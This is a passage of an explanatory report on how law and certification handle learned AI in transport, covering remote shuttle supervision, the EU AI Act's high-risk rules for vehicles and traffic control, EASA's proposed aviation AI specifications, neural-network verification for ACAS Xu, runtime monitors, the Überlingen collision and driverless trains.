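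The self-driving entity would have to explain why the shuttle drove into a cyclist, and the licensed operator would have to explain why its staff approved the manoeuvre. If they are separate companies, the operator can argue that the shuttle's own system should have checked the lane, and the self-driving entity can argue that a human had said it was clear. The Act gives the remote worker no specific duties and no immunity, because someone outside the vehicle cannot be a user-in-charge. Ordinary criminal law still applies to the worker, and a court might have to decide whether approving a manoeuvre can amount to driving.

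The rules in both countries gave the supervisor a real choice, because the shuttle was stationary and would have stayed there after a refusal. In practice, though, a refusal leaves passengers stuck and a street blocked, and other vehicles may need instructions. The shuttle also proposed the manoeuvre, which suggests that its software had classed it as safe. The supervisor may approve because the shuttle will check, while the manufacturer treats the approval as a check on the shuttle. Both the supervisor and the shuttle rely on the same cameras, so neither can detect the cyclist hidden by the van.

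Even a clear image is out of date by the time the shuttle moves. If the image takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the supervisor studies it for three seconds and the shuttle pulls out 0.7 seconds later, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h has travelled 20 metres in those four seconds. The supervisor can therefore judge whether the shuttle may use the oncoming lane, but not whether the lane will be free when the shuttle pulls out.

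That second decision belongs to the vehicle, which can creep forward until its sensors can see past the van. The German ordinance comes close to this division: the supervisor gives permission, and the vehicle remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre safely. This division protects the cyclist only if the network recognises the bicycle once it comes into view. If the screen marks the hidden area and the supervisor can refuse without penalty, the supervisor has a real choice about whether to give permission, but still has no control over what the network recognises.

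## The EU AI Act in vehicles and in road traffic control

German and British law contain few rules specifically for the learned software in a driverless shuttle. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is about such software, but its main safety requirements do not apply directly to the shuttle. They can apply directly to a learned system that controls the traffic lights at a junction the shuttle crosses.

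These requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, apply to "high-risk" AI. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or is such a product itself. Under Article 6(2), AI is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as managing road traffic.

### Cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment

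Annex I has two sections. High-risk AI in Section A products, such as lifts and toys, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B contains the transport laws. For high-risk AI in products under these laws, Article 2(2) provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". This wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. The list omits Articles 8 to 15, so a car's pedestrian-detection network can be high-risk in law without having to meet the requirements in those articles.

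Instead, Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws. Each adds nearly the same sentence, providing that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI under the sector law.

| Sector | Law | Amending article |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, vans, buses and lorries: approval | Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | 107 |
| Cars, vans, buses and lorries: general safety, including automated driving | Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 | 109 |
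| Tractors | Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 | 103 |
| Motorcycles and light four-wheelers | Regulation (EU) No 168/2013 | 104 |
| Trains | Directive (EU) 2016/797 | 106 |
| Marine equipment | Directive 2014/90/EU | 105 |
| Civil aviation | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 | 108 |
| Aviation security equipment | Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 | 102 |

The duty falls on the Commission, not manufacturers, and it is weak. The Commission could still comply if it considered the Act's data requirements, decided that existing vehicle tests are enough, and adopted a rule that doesn't mention training data.

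The Omnibus left the transport laws in Section B and moved machinery there from Section A. It also added the sentence to seven more articles of the aviation law, under which Europe's aviation safety agency has proposed rules for AI. For machinery, the Commission must adopt requirements that reflect those of the Act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, whereas vehicle law has no such deadline.

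In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union wrote that sector laws would incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", and it named no vehicle rule that had already done so. The Commission's duty to take the requirements into account began only on 27 July 2026, after it had adopted the rules on automated valet parking in March. The duty does not bind the United Nations forum that wrote Regulation No. 185. In the meantime, the new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of whether a vehicle's AI would meet Articles 8 to 15, even though those articles do not bind its manufacturer.

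### Why traffic control is different

Annex III, point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Such a system is high-risk under Article 6(2), so the exception in Article 2(2), which covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), does not apply. The Act lists these systems because a failure could endanger many people at once and disrupt ordinary life.

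Under the amended definition in Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently. The software is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is efficiency. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, applies the same reasoning to lane assistance in cars.

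Likewise, a traffic controller sold only as a way to shorten journeys would still be a safety component if a wrong speed limit could cause a crash. The Omnibus confirmed this in a new Article 6(1b), which overrides an exemption for AI that only improves performance or convenience.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower on infrastructure. A component counts only if it performs a safety function that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the Omnibus, and this test fits poorly with Article 6(1b).

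The draft guidelines classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic flow, partly because traffic systems can function without it. That reason is unconvincing, since the draft also counts a detector for heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, although staff can manage the bridges without it. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

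According to the European Commission, the system must also be used by a "critical entity" to count as high-risk. This is an organisation that a member state has identified as essential under a separate law on resilience. The same system could therefore be high-risk on a national motorway but not in a small town. A critical entity need not reveal its status to suppliers, so a supplier may not know whether the high-risk rules will apply. It can follow them anyway, or wait for the buyer to require this in the contract.

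The draft also takes into account backup systems that could prevent the harm. A traffic-light cabinet usually contains a separate monitor that stops crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time. A road authority might reasonably argue that this monitor keeps the learned controller from causing harm through conflicting green lights, but the monitor cannot detect that a speed sign shows 120 km/h just before a queue.

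### When the rules apply

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Commission must take the requirements into account in new transport rules. |
| 2 December 2027 | The requirements apply to Annex III systems, including traffic control. The original date was 2 August 2026. |
| 2 August 2028 | The requirements apply to AI in Section A products. The original date was 2 August 2027. |
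| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply. |

A system that reaches the market before the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. A public road authority that installed a controller in November 2027 could run it for nearly three years before the requirements applied. The exemption has no end date for a private motorway company. It is unclear whether retraining the controller's neural network would count as a significant design change.

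Suppliers that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

### A learned controller on a motorway

Suppose that in 2028 a motorway authority that counts as a critical entity buys a learned controller for a busy ten-kilometre stretch. Every 15 seconds the controller reads traffic counts and speeds from sensors in the road, then sets ten overhead speed signs, four signals that hold back cars joining the motorway, and the traffic lights at the end of one exit. The supplier trained it in simulation and on two years of recorded traffic.

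Under Article 9, the supplier must identify known and foreseeable risks, reduce them, and keep the analysis up to date while the controller is in use. One risk is that the controller leaves the limit at 120 km/h before a queue hidden by a bend. Another is that it holds back so many joining cars that they block an ambulance on the local road. Hand-written rules can reduce some risks, for example by preventing the displayed speed from falling by more than 20 km/h between neighbouring signs. The supplier must test the controller against thresholds set in advance. The Act contains no figures for these thresholds, so the supplier has to choose and justify them, as it would under ISO/PAS 8800.

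Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Two years of recordings may include hundreds of rush hours but only a few crashes in fog. Simulation can add more, but simulated drivers may obey a 60 km/h sign that many real drivers ignore. Once the controller is in service, new recordings show only how traffic behaved under the limits it set, so engineers who retrain it cannot see what would have happened under different limits.

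The controller must also keep automatic records under Article 12. The supplier and the authority must keep any logs they control for at least six months. In that time the controller produces nearly 16 million outputs, at a rate of 15 every 15 seconds. To be useful after a crash, the log should include the sensor readings, the software version and the operator's commands. Someone who sues a year after a crash may find that the log no longer exists.

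Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which is hard to define here because nobody can mark the correct speed limit for a particular minute the way an annotator marks a pedestrian in an image. Crash counts help little at first. If the stretch normally has ten injury crashes a year, the count can vary from about 5 to 16 by chance alone, so one good year proves little. As with robotaxis, the supplier would have to rely on more frequent events, such as hard braking at the end of queues.

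### Whether an operator can judge the decisions

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The person responsible must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. The authority must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require an engineering degree, which German law requires of a technical supervisor, or set a response time, such as California's 30 seconds for emergency calls.

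No operator could check every output. Someone who needs ten seconds for each can check 360 an hour, a tenth of the total. Even if nine out of ten outputs repeated the previous setting and could be skipped, checking the rest would take the whole hour.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk and the context, but not approval of each output. For example, the operator could cap the speed limit that the controller can set for the stretch. The software could also raise an alarm when the controller sets a much higher limit than a simple hand-written rule would. But if the rule uses the same road sensors as the controller, both may miss a car that has broken down between two sensors.

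Suppose an operator notices that car on a camera after one minute and lowers the limit. With 1,200 vehicles an hour in the lane, 20 have already passed the sign showing the wrong speed. Their safety depends on the controller, the road and the drivers' own attention, because the override helps only those who come later.

Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the draft guidelines human involvement does not change a system's classification, so a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding an operator who approves the output. The Act does require human oversight once a system is high-risk.

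### A safe stop for a junction

Under Article 14, the stop procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define "safe state". A driverless car can usually stop at the roadside, but when the controller at a junction stops, traffic keeps coming and something else has to regulate it.

Fixed timing is usually the best choice for the traffic lights at the motorway exit. A hand-written programme still separates crossing traffic and gives pedestrians their turn. The switch to fixed timing must not be instant, because a pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second needs ten seconds to cross a 12-metre road. The programme may also suit the traffic badly. A 300-metre exit lane holds about 43 cars at seven metres each, so if five more cars arrive each minute than the lights let through, the queue reaches the motorway in under nine minutes. The operator has that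 long to choose a better programme or send someone to direct traffic.

Flashing amber warns drivers and leaves them to follow the signs and the usual priority rules. This can work at a quiet junction with a clear view, and it is better if the lights themselves are faulty and might show green to crossing traffic. At a busy exit, drivers may wait a long time for a gap, and pedestrians lose their protected crossing time.

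Traffic signals should go dark only as a last resort, when the power fails or a fault makes every display unreliable. Dark signals give no warning, and drivers may not notice an unlit junction at night. Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco showed that dark signals can also cause trouble for automated vehicles, even those that can handle a single dark signal correctly.

The speed signs need a different safe state. If a sign shows 60 km/h because of a queue, switching it off restores the normal limit, perhaps 120 km/h. With the reaction time and braking assumed in earlier examples, a driver needs about 45 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 120 km/h. The signs should therefore keep showing the lower limit until an operator checks the road. A single stop button would have to hold the speed signs as they are while switching the traffic lights to another programme.

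### Whether vehicles should stay under sector law

The main argument for sector law is that it avoids assessing the same product twice. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, makes this point about machinery, whose manufacturers in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The case is at least as strong for cars, because a type-approval authority already tests the whole vehicle. Vehicle rules can also be more precise. Regulation No. 157 specifies how a driver overrides automated lane keeping and how long a takeover request lasts, while Article 14 of the AI Act would add only a general duty of oversight. A literal stop button could also be dangerous in a moving car.

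Opponents can point out that Regulation No. 185 has no requirement for training data comparable to Article 10, which calls for data suited to the intended use and a check for biases that could affect safety. Such a check might have revealed that nobody in SMIRK's training images was dressed like the construction worker its anomaly detector later rejected. The Commission also has no deadline, so it could leave this gap open for years.

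Applying the Act directly does not guarantee outside scrutiny, however. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the European Union. The supplier of the motorway controller therefore assesses its own compliance, whereas a carmaker must convince an authority before selling the car. Applying the Act directly to cars would add duties about data and records to an approval procedure that is already stricter, but it would also cause some duplication. A deadline like the one for machinery could bring the same duties into vehicle law without a second assessment.

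## Europe's proposed rules for AI in aircraft and air traffic control

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft only through aviation law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drafted specifications to apply them in aviation. EASA published the draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and expects it to maintain the current level of safety and help innovation. Aviation's usual method of checking software depends on a chain of written requirements, and a neural network breaks that chain.

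### From a requirement to a line of code

Manufacturers use DO-178C, a standard from 2011, to show authorities that airborne software is fit for use. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect an error could have. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives to meet, while Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

For example, a system might have to warn the crew when the aircraft is below 750 feet with its landing gear up and its engines at low thrust. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones, and a programmer writes code for each. Reviewers then check that every requirement has code and tests, and that every line of code traces back to a requirement, so that the program contains no unrequested functions.

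At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough here. In one, all three conditions hold and the warning should sound. In each of the other three, a different condition fails while the other two hold, and the warning should stay silent. If the programmer forgot to check the landing gear, the test in which only that condition fails would reveal the error.

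Now suppose a neural network finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers can still write the top requirement, such as how accurately the network must locate the runway. They cannot break it down into a requirement for each parameter, because training adjusts all the parameters together and none has a clear meaning of its own. EASA (2026) acknowledges, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that the usual "flow-down of requirements" may not fully describe such behaviour. Coverage tests are also little help, as with the pedestrian detector, because a single image runs nearly all of the code.

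Engineers can also completely fix a program that lacks a landing-gear check, but a network that misses one runway in 1,000 images will probably still miss some after retraining. The aircraft's safety assessment therefore has to allow for an error rate. Authorities expect failures that could destroy a large aircraft to have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

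*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) adds that machine-learning teams train and revise repeatedly, while aviation standards call for documents at the end of fixed phases. It cites a literature review that found formal verification, runtime monitoring and limits on a system's architecture each meet only some of the certification objectives.

### What NPA 2025-07 covers

The proposal sets general requirements for all areas of aviation. According to Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, it covers data-driven AI that assists people or works with them. The requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do and how much the system decides. EASA describes the second factor with four levels, which differ from SAE's levels for cars. The examples in the table are illustrations.

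| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Software sorts recorded engine data. |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | A display suggests airports for a diversion, and the pilot chooses. |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system steers the aircraft along a taxiway while the crew watches. |
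| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone flies without anyone supervising it. |

The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA said it would also initially limit how critical to safety an AI system may be. AI that learns in operation is excluded from certified environments. Engineers must retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

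On human factors, EASA wants people to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, an override and a way to recover from failures. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The NPA builds on a 2024 EASA concept paper with separate parts on explanations during operation, human-AI teaming, interface design, errors and failures. Explanations need care because they take time to read. If the taxiing system steers towards a closed taxiway at 10 metres per second, the aircraft travels 40 metres while the crew spends four seconds reading why.

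The ethics requirements are more unusual for an aircraft. In presentation slides, EASA asks developers to ensure that a Level 2 system does not create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate its user. These risks have little relevance to a runway detector, but a talking cockpit assistant could persuade a tired pilot to accept a poor plan. The list in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also includes privacy, unfair bias and loss of skill. Loss of skill directly affects intervention, since a pilot who rarely steers on the ground may be slow to take over.

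AI can also affect an aircraft without being aboard. If an AI tool that engineers use to find cracks in X-ray images of parts misses one, the cracked part may be installed on an aircraft. EASA argues that such a tool may not need qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

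### Comments and the next proposals

EASA first planned a three-month consultation but kept it open until 10 March 2026, according to a list it published. In September, EASA had yet to respond to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and that systems whose reasoning nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks and Level 2, where the AI makes some decisions. EASA has had a more modest aim since 2021, when it wrote of opening the "AI black box" only "as much as practicable" (Aviation Today, 2021). The pilots also demand that the label "AI" not lower the standard of control. This is easier to reconcile with the NPA, since EASA also maintains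 that AI cannot lower safety expectations.

Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the training company CAE were in the group that helped draft the NPA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Their experience is useful, but some may also seek approval under the rules.

A second NPA will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA promised it for 2026 but had not published it as of September. EASA's plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft certification to ground handling. In the meantime, EASA can set special conditions, which are extra requirements for one certification project. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA said it was already using its concept papers in this way.

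EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge. It also explores Level 3, where EASA expects the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present". Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez, a flight school, told Halldale that people can override a Level 3A system but not a Level 3B one. He also said EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, but EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities gives no such date.

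### Learning assurance for a runway detector

Learning assurance is EASA's counterpart to the process that DO-178C prescribes for ordinary software (Werner, 2025, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*). Engineers cannot trace requirements to individual parameters, so they must justify the data, the training and the tests instead. The work on the runway network would go through six steps.

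Engineers first define the operating conditions. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. For example, an aircraft may be able to land in thick fog with radio guidance, while the ODD of its camera-based neural network requires visibility of at least three kilometres. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) stresses that the component's ODD also guides the selection, collection and preparation of data. Werner points out that EASA gives developers no format or method for defining the ODD.

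The data requirements follow from these conditions. The images must represent them accurately, with correct labels, traceable sources and independent sets for training and testing. One way to look for gaps is to divide each condition into intervals, so that every combination of intervals forms a box (a "hypercube"). Suppose the ODD has six conditions: distance, height, sideways position, sun angle, visibility and runway width. With ten intervals each, there are

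10<sup>6</sup> = 1,000,000

boxes, and 20 images in each would require 20 million images. Two more conditions, such as rain and runway slope, would raise the number of boxes to 100 million. Some combinations never occur, but the engineers have to justify leaving them out. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and this is a significant engineering hurdle when there are many conditions.

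The team then trains the network and records its design, the training settings and the reasons for choosing one candidate over another. It also checks that the network has not just memorised its examples, for instance by learning the hills around ten familiar airports instead of what a runway looks like.

To verify the trained model, the team tests it on images not used in training. It is hard to show that good results will carry over to new images, which EASA calls generalisation. If the model detects the runway in all 20 test images from one box, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate there is below about 14%. They must therefore argue that results from one box are also evidence about neighbouring boxes, because the network's output changes smoothly between them. They test this by changing images slightly, for example by adding a little haze, and checking that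 the detected position of the runway does not jump.

In verification of the implementation, engineers have to show that the model installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested and produces its output in time. The two versions can differ because teams usually train on powerful computers with high-precision numbers, while the aircraft's processor may store each parameter as one of only 256 values. If parameters range from −4 to 4, these values are about 0.03 apart, and small rounding errors can build up from layer to layer. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) covers this transfer to the aircraft for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight.

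Once the system is in service, the operator or manufacturer monitors measurable indicators for deviations and keeps records. For example, if airports replace their old runway lamps with brighter LEDs, the network may become less accurate at night even though the network itself hasn't changed. A useful indicator would be how often the camera's position estimate differs from satellite positioning, since the crew may not notice small errors in good weather.

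### Neural networks in place of the ACAS Xu tables

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used an optimisation method to work out in advance the best manoeuvre for each of a very large number of situations, and stored the results in a table. For horizontal manoeuvres, the table has five possible answers: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. During flight, the system looks up the situation closest to the current one.

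The table for one version takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Each network has five inputs, including the intruder's distance and direction, six layers of 50 nodes, and 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks fit in about 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the original table.

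 Thirty gigabytes is roughly what a cheap memory card holds, but a manufacturer cannot simply plug one into certified avionics, so the saving matters.

A table gives one answer for each entry, and engineers can check the entries one by one. A network also gives answers for the infinitely many situations in between. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presents a method for proving properties of all these answers at once. Each node in the network passes on a positive number unchanged or replaces a negative one with zero. If one fixes which of the two each node does, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, far too many to try. The Reluplex program searches for an input that violates the property, and fixes what a node does only when the search depends on it. If the program can show that no such input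 exists, the property is proved.

| Situation | Required answer | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | About 8 hours in total |
| Intruder near, coming from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked | About 5 hours |
| Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network checked | About 50 hours |
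| Large vertical separation, after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Counterexample found | About 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer within the time limit | – |

Later programs are much faster. Shiqi Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 that theirs was about 200 times as fast on average.

The proofs are still narrower than the descriptions suggest. The proof about an intruder from the left covers only distances of 250 to 400 feet and headings within about 0.3 degrees of directly opposite to the drone's. The calculations also assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's processor rounds numbers. Each proof covers a single answer, but an encounter involves a series of them, during which the system switches between networks, the sensors make errors and the other aircraft may turn. Nobody has shown from these properties alone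 that the two aircraft will miss each other.

Even so, ACAS Xu is a favourable case. Its five inputs have physical meanings, so engineers can express "straight ahead and approaching" as numbers, whereas nobody can express "a runway in haze" as limits on the brightness of individual pixels. The table also provides correct answers to compare with the networks' answers. Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) keep the parts of the table that cover situations where the networks might answer differently, and use the small networks elsewhere.

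### A simple monitor with a simple backup

Runtime assurance is a different approach, designed for learned components that engineers may never fully verify. A simple monitor, which they can verify by conventional means, checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a safe region and, if so, hands control to a simpler backup.

Suppose a learned system steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second, using a camera. The monitor ignores the camera and measures the distance from the wheels to the taxiway's edge by satellite and inertial positioning. The backup only brakes. If the aircraft drifts sideways by 0.5 metres for every 10 metres forward, and the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second squared, then:

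- detection and handover take half a second, in which the aircraft drifts 0.25 metres;
- braking takes 25 metres, in which it drifts another 1.25 metres;
- the position measurement may be wrong by 1 metre.

The monitor must therefore act while it still measures at least 2.5 metres to the edge. If the wheels normally run four metres from the edge, the learned system can let the aircraft drift 1.5 metres before the monitor intervenes. A larger margin would protect against faster drift but cause more unnecessary stops, which can block other aircraft on the taxiway.

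The engineers now have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the brakes work, which DO-178C can handle, rather than that the network always finds the centre line. But the monitor protects only against what it can measure. It detects the edge but would not stop the aircraft from hitting a lorry parked on the centre line. The backup must also be safe whenever the monitor triggers it. Braking is usually safe on the ground, but an aircraft in the air cannot stop, so its backup must be able to fly it.

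### Why both crews must know whom to obey

The monitor intervenes on the taxiway without anyone's approval, but in flight the crew usually decides. Under the international rules of the air, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. In one situation, however, the rules specify in advance whose instruction the pilot should follow.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which uses logic that people designed, not a neural network. When two aircraft come too close, their systems exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". EU rules require crews to follow this instruction immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise. The pilot keeps final authority, but may depart from the instruction only if following it would endanger the aircraft. The system's designers assume that a pilot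 starts to respond within five seconds.

That order was unclear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the visual warning that should have alerted him. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last 43 seconds:

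1. The controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed.
3. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction and continued to descend. After another seven seconds the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own.
4. The aircraft collided 29 seconds after that, and all 71 people aboard died.

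The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had obeyed TCAS or both had obeyed the controller. If both had obeyed TCAS, each responding after five seconds and then climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would have been roughly 1,500 feet apart after 36 seconds. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. Instead, the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

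The investigators found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to apply and no time to work one out. Afterwards the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated explicitly that TCAS takes priority. A newer version, compulsory in European airspace since December 2015, is better at reversing its instructions when one crew does the opposite.

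Giving the machine priority makes sense here because the two TCAS units coordinate automatically within moments, while a controller has to notice the conflict, speak, and wait for a crew to answer. This priority is hard to reconcile with the European Cockpit Association's demand that humans remain the sole decision-makers. The rule works because both crews know it before they take off, and it would work equally well for a system with a learned component. Whether such a system should get the same priority depends on the evidence about its outputs.

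### What controllers would have to do

EASA's plans cover air traffic control. Waller lists detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft as one possible use, and the 2024 concept paper includes a case in which AI predicts how fast aircraft will climb or descend. EASA intends to amend the rules for air navigation services, their ground equipment and controllers' licences.

The first NPA contains only the general requirements. A controller who uses AI should understand its limits, receive suitable explanations and training, and be able to override it. The second NPA is to set out detailed duties for controllers. EASA's questions for authorities include whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

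Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on at 450 knots each. They close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so a warning at 60 miles gives the controller 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they are less than five miles apart, the usual minimum. One of them is climbing, and the AI predicts that it will pass 1,000 feet above the other. If the AI overestimates the climb rate by 300 feet per minute, its altitude prediction will be 1,100 feet too high by then, which is more than the predicted separation. The controller has enough time to intervene but may see no reason to, because the display shows no conflict. The power to override the AI is of little use here unless the display shows how uncertain the prediction is or a second method checks it.

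A Level 2 tool that sent instructions to aircraft by itself would raise the same problem as the Überlingen collision. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, a human controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Crews report TCAS instructions by radio, so the tool would have to receive those reports too. Otherwise it could keep instructing an aircraft to descend, as the controller in Zurich did.

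### The American roadmap and the joint standard

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Like EASA, the FAA wants to proceed in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which doesn't change in service, from "learning" AI, which does, and considers learned AI easier to fit into existing methods.

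The two agencies differ more in the form their rules take. EASA is drafting a new set of specifications under the AI Act, while the FAA plans to work as far as possible within existing aviation rules and with industry standards. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and use it. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming", but it also asks who remains responsible for a decision. The FAA took part in the group that helped draft EASA's proposal, so the agencies' practical requirements may stay closer than their vocabulary.

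Both agencies need a detailed process that manufacturers can follow, as they follow DO-178C for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, is writing one, numbered ARP6983/ED-324. Its role would be similar to ISO/PAS 8800's for road vehicles. EASA wrote in 2024 that it would use the committee's progress to complete its guidance on how to comply.

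The standard went out for open consultation in 2025, and *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* still cited that draft in August 2026. Until the standard and EASA's rules are final, a manufacturer that wants to certify a learned component has to agree with the authority on the evidence for each project.

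## Driverless trains and learned obstacle detection

Driverless trains have carried passengers for more than forty years without needing learned components, for which aircraft manufacturers are still awaiting final rules. Lille's metro has been driverless since 1983. Its builders, like those of later driverless metros, removed almost everything a driver would have to look out for.

### Closed track and hand-written signalling

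A driverless metro runs in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and has no level crossings. Platform doors usually keep passengers off the track. Nuremberg's driverless lines have no such doors, so their stations use radio beams across the track to stop trains if someone falls onto it.

The signalling keeps trains apart. Equipment along the line detects which sections of track trains occupy, and a system called an interlocking locks the points and clears a train to proceed only if its route is free. A computer on the train calculates when it must brake at the latest, and applies the brakes if necessary. The inputs are few and definite, such as whether a set of points has locked, so programmers can write complete rules for them. The signalling does not detect people or fallen trees, but both are rare on a closed line.

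Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, a report by the train maker Siemens Mobility, list five grades of automation (GoA):

| Grade | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver drives on sight, without technical protection. | Many trams |
| GoA1 | The driver drives, and equipment brakes the train if it passes a stop signal. | Most main-line trains |
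| GoA2 | The train accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver watches the track. | Thameslink in central London |
| GoA3 | Nobody sits at the front, but an attendant aboard deals with emergencies. | Docklands Light Railway |
| GoA4 | The train needs no staff aboard. | Nuremberg's driverless metro lines |

Existing GoA4 systems match SAE's Level 4 for cars better than Level 5, since a driverless metro can run only on its own line. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, equate GoA4 with Level 5.

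### Detecting a person at 480 metres

Regional trains pass level crossings, unfenced fields and platforms without screen doors. The driver has to notice a person or a tree on the track, sound the horn and brake. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe.trAIn* that conventional automation cannot do this reliably enough, so developers turn to cameras, laser scanners and learned detectors. Meller and colleagues know of no product for fully automatic operation on open main lines. Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Western Australia come close, but they cross thinly populated country and carry no passengers.

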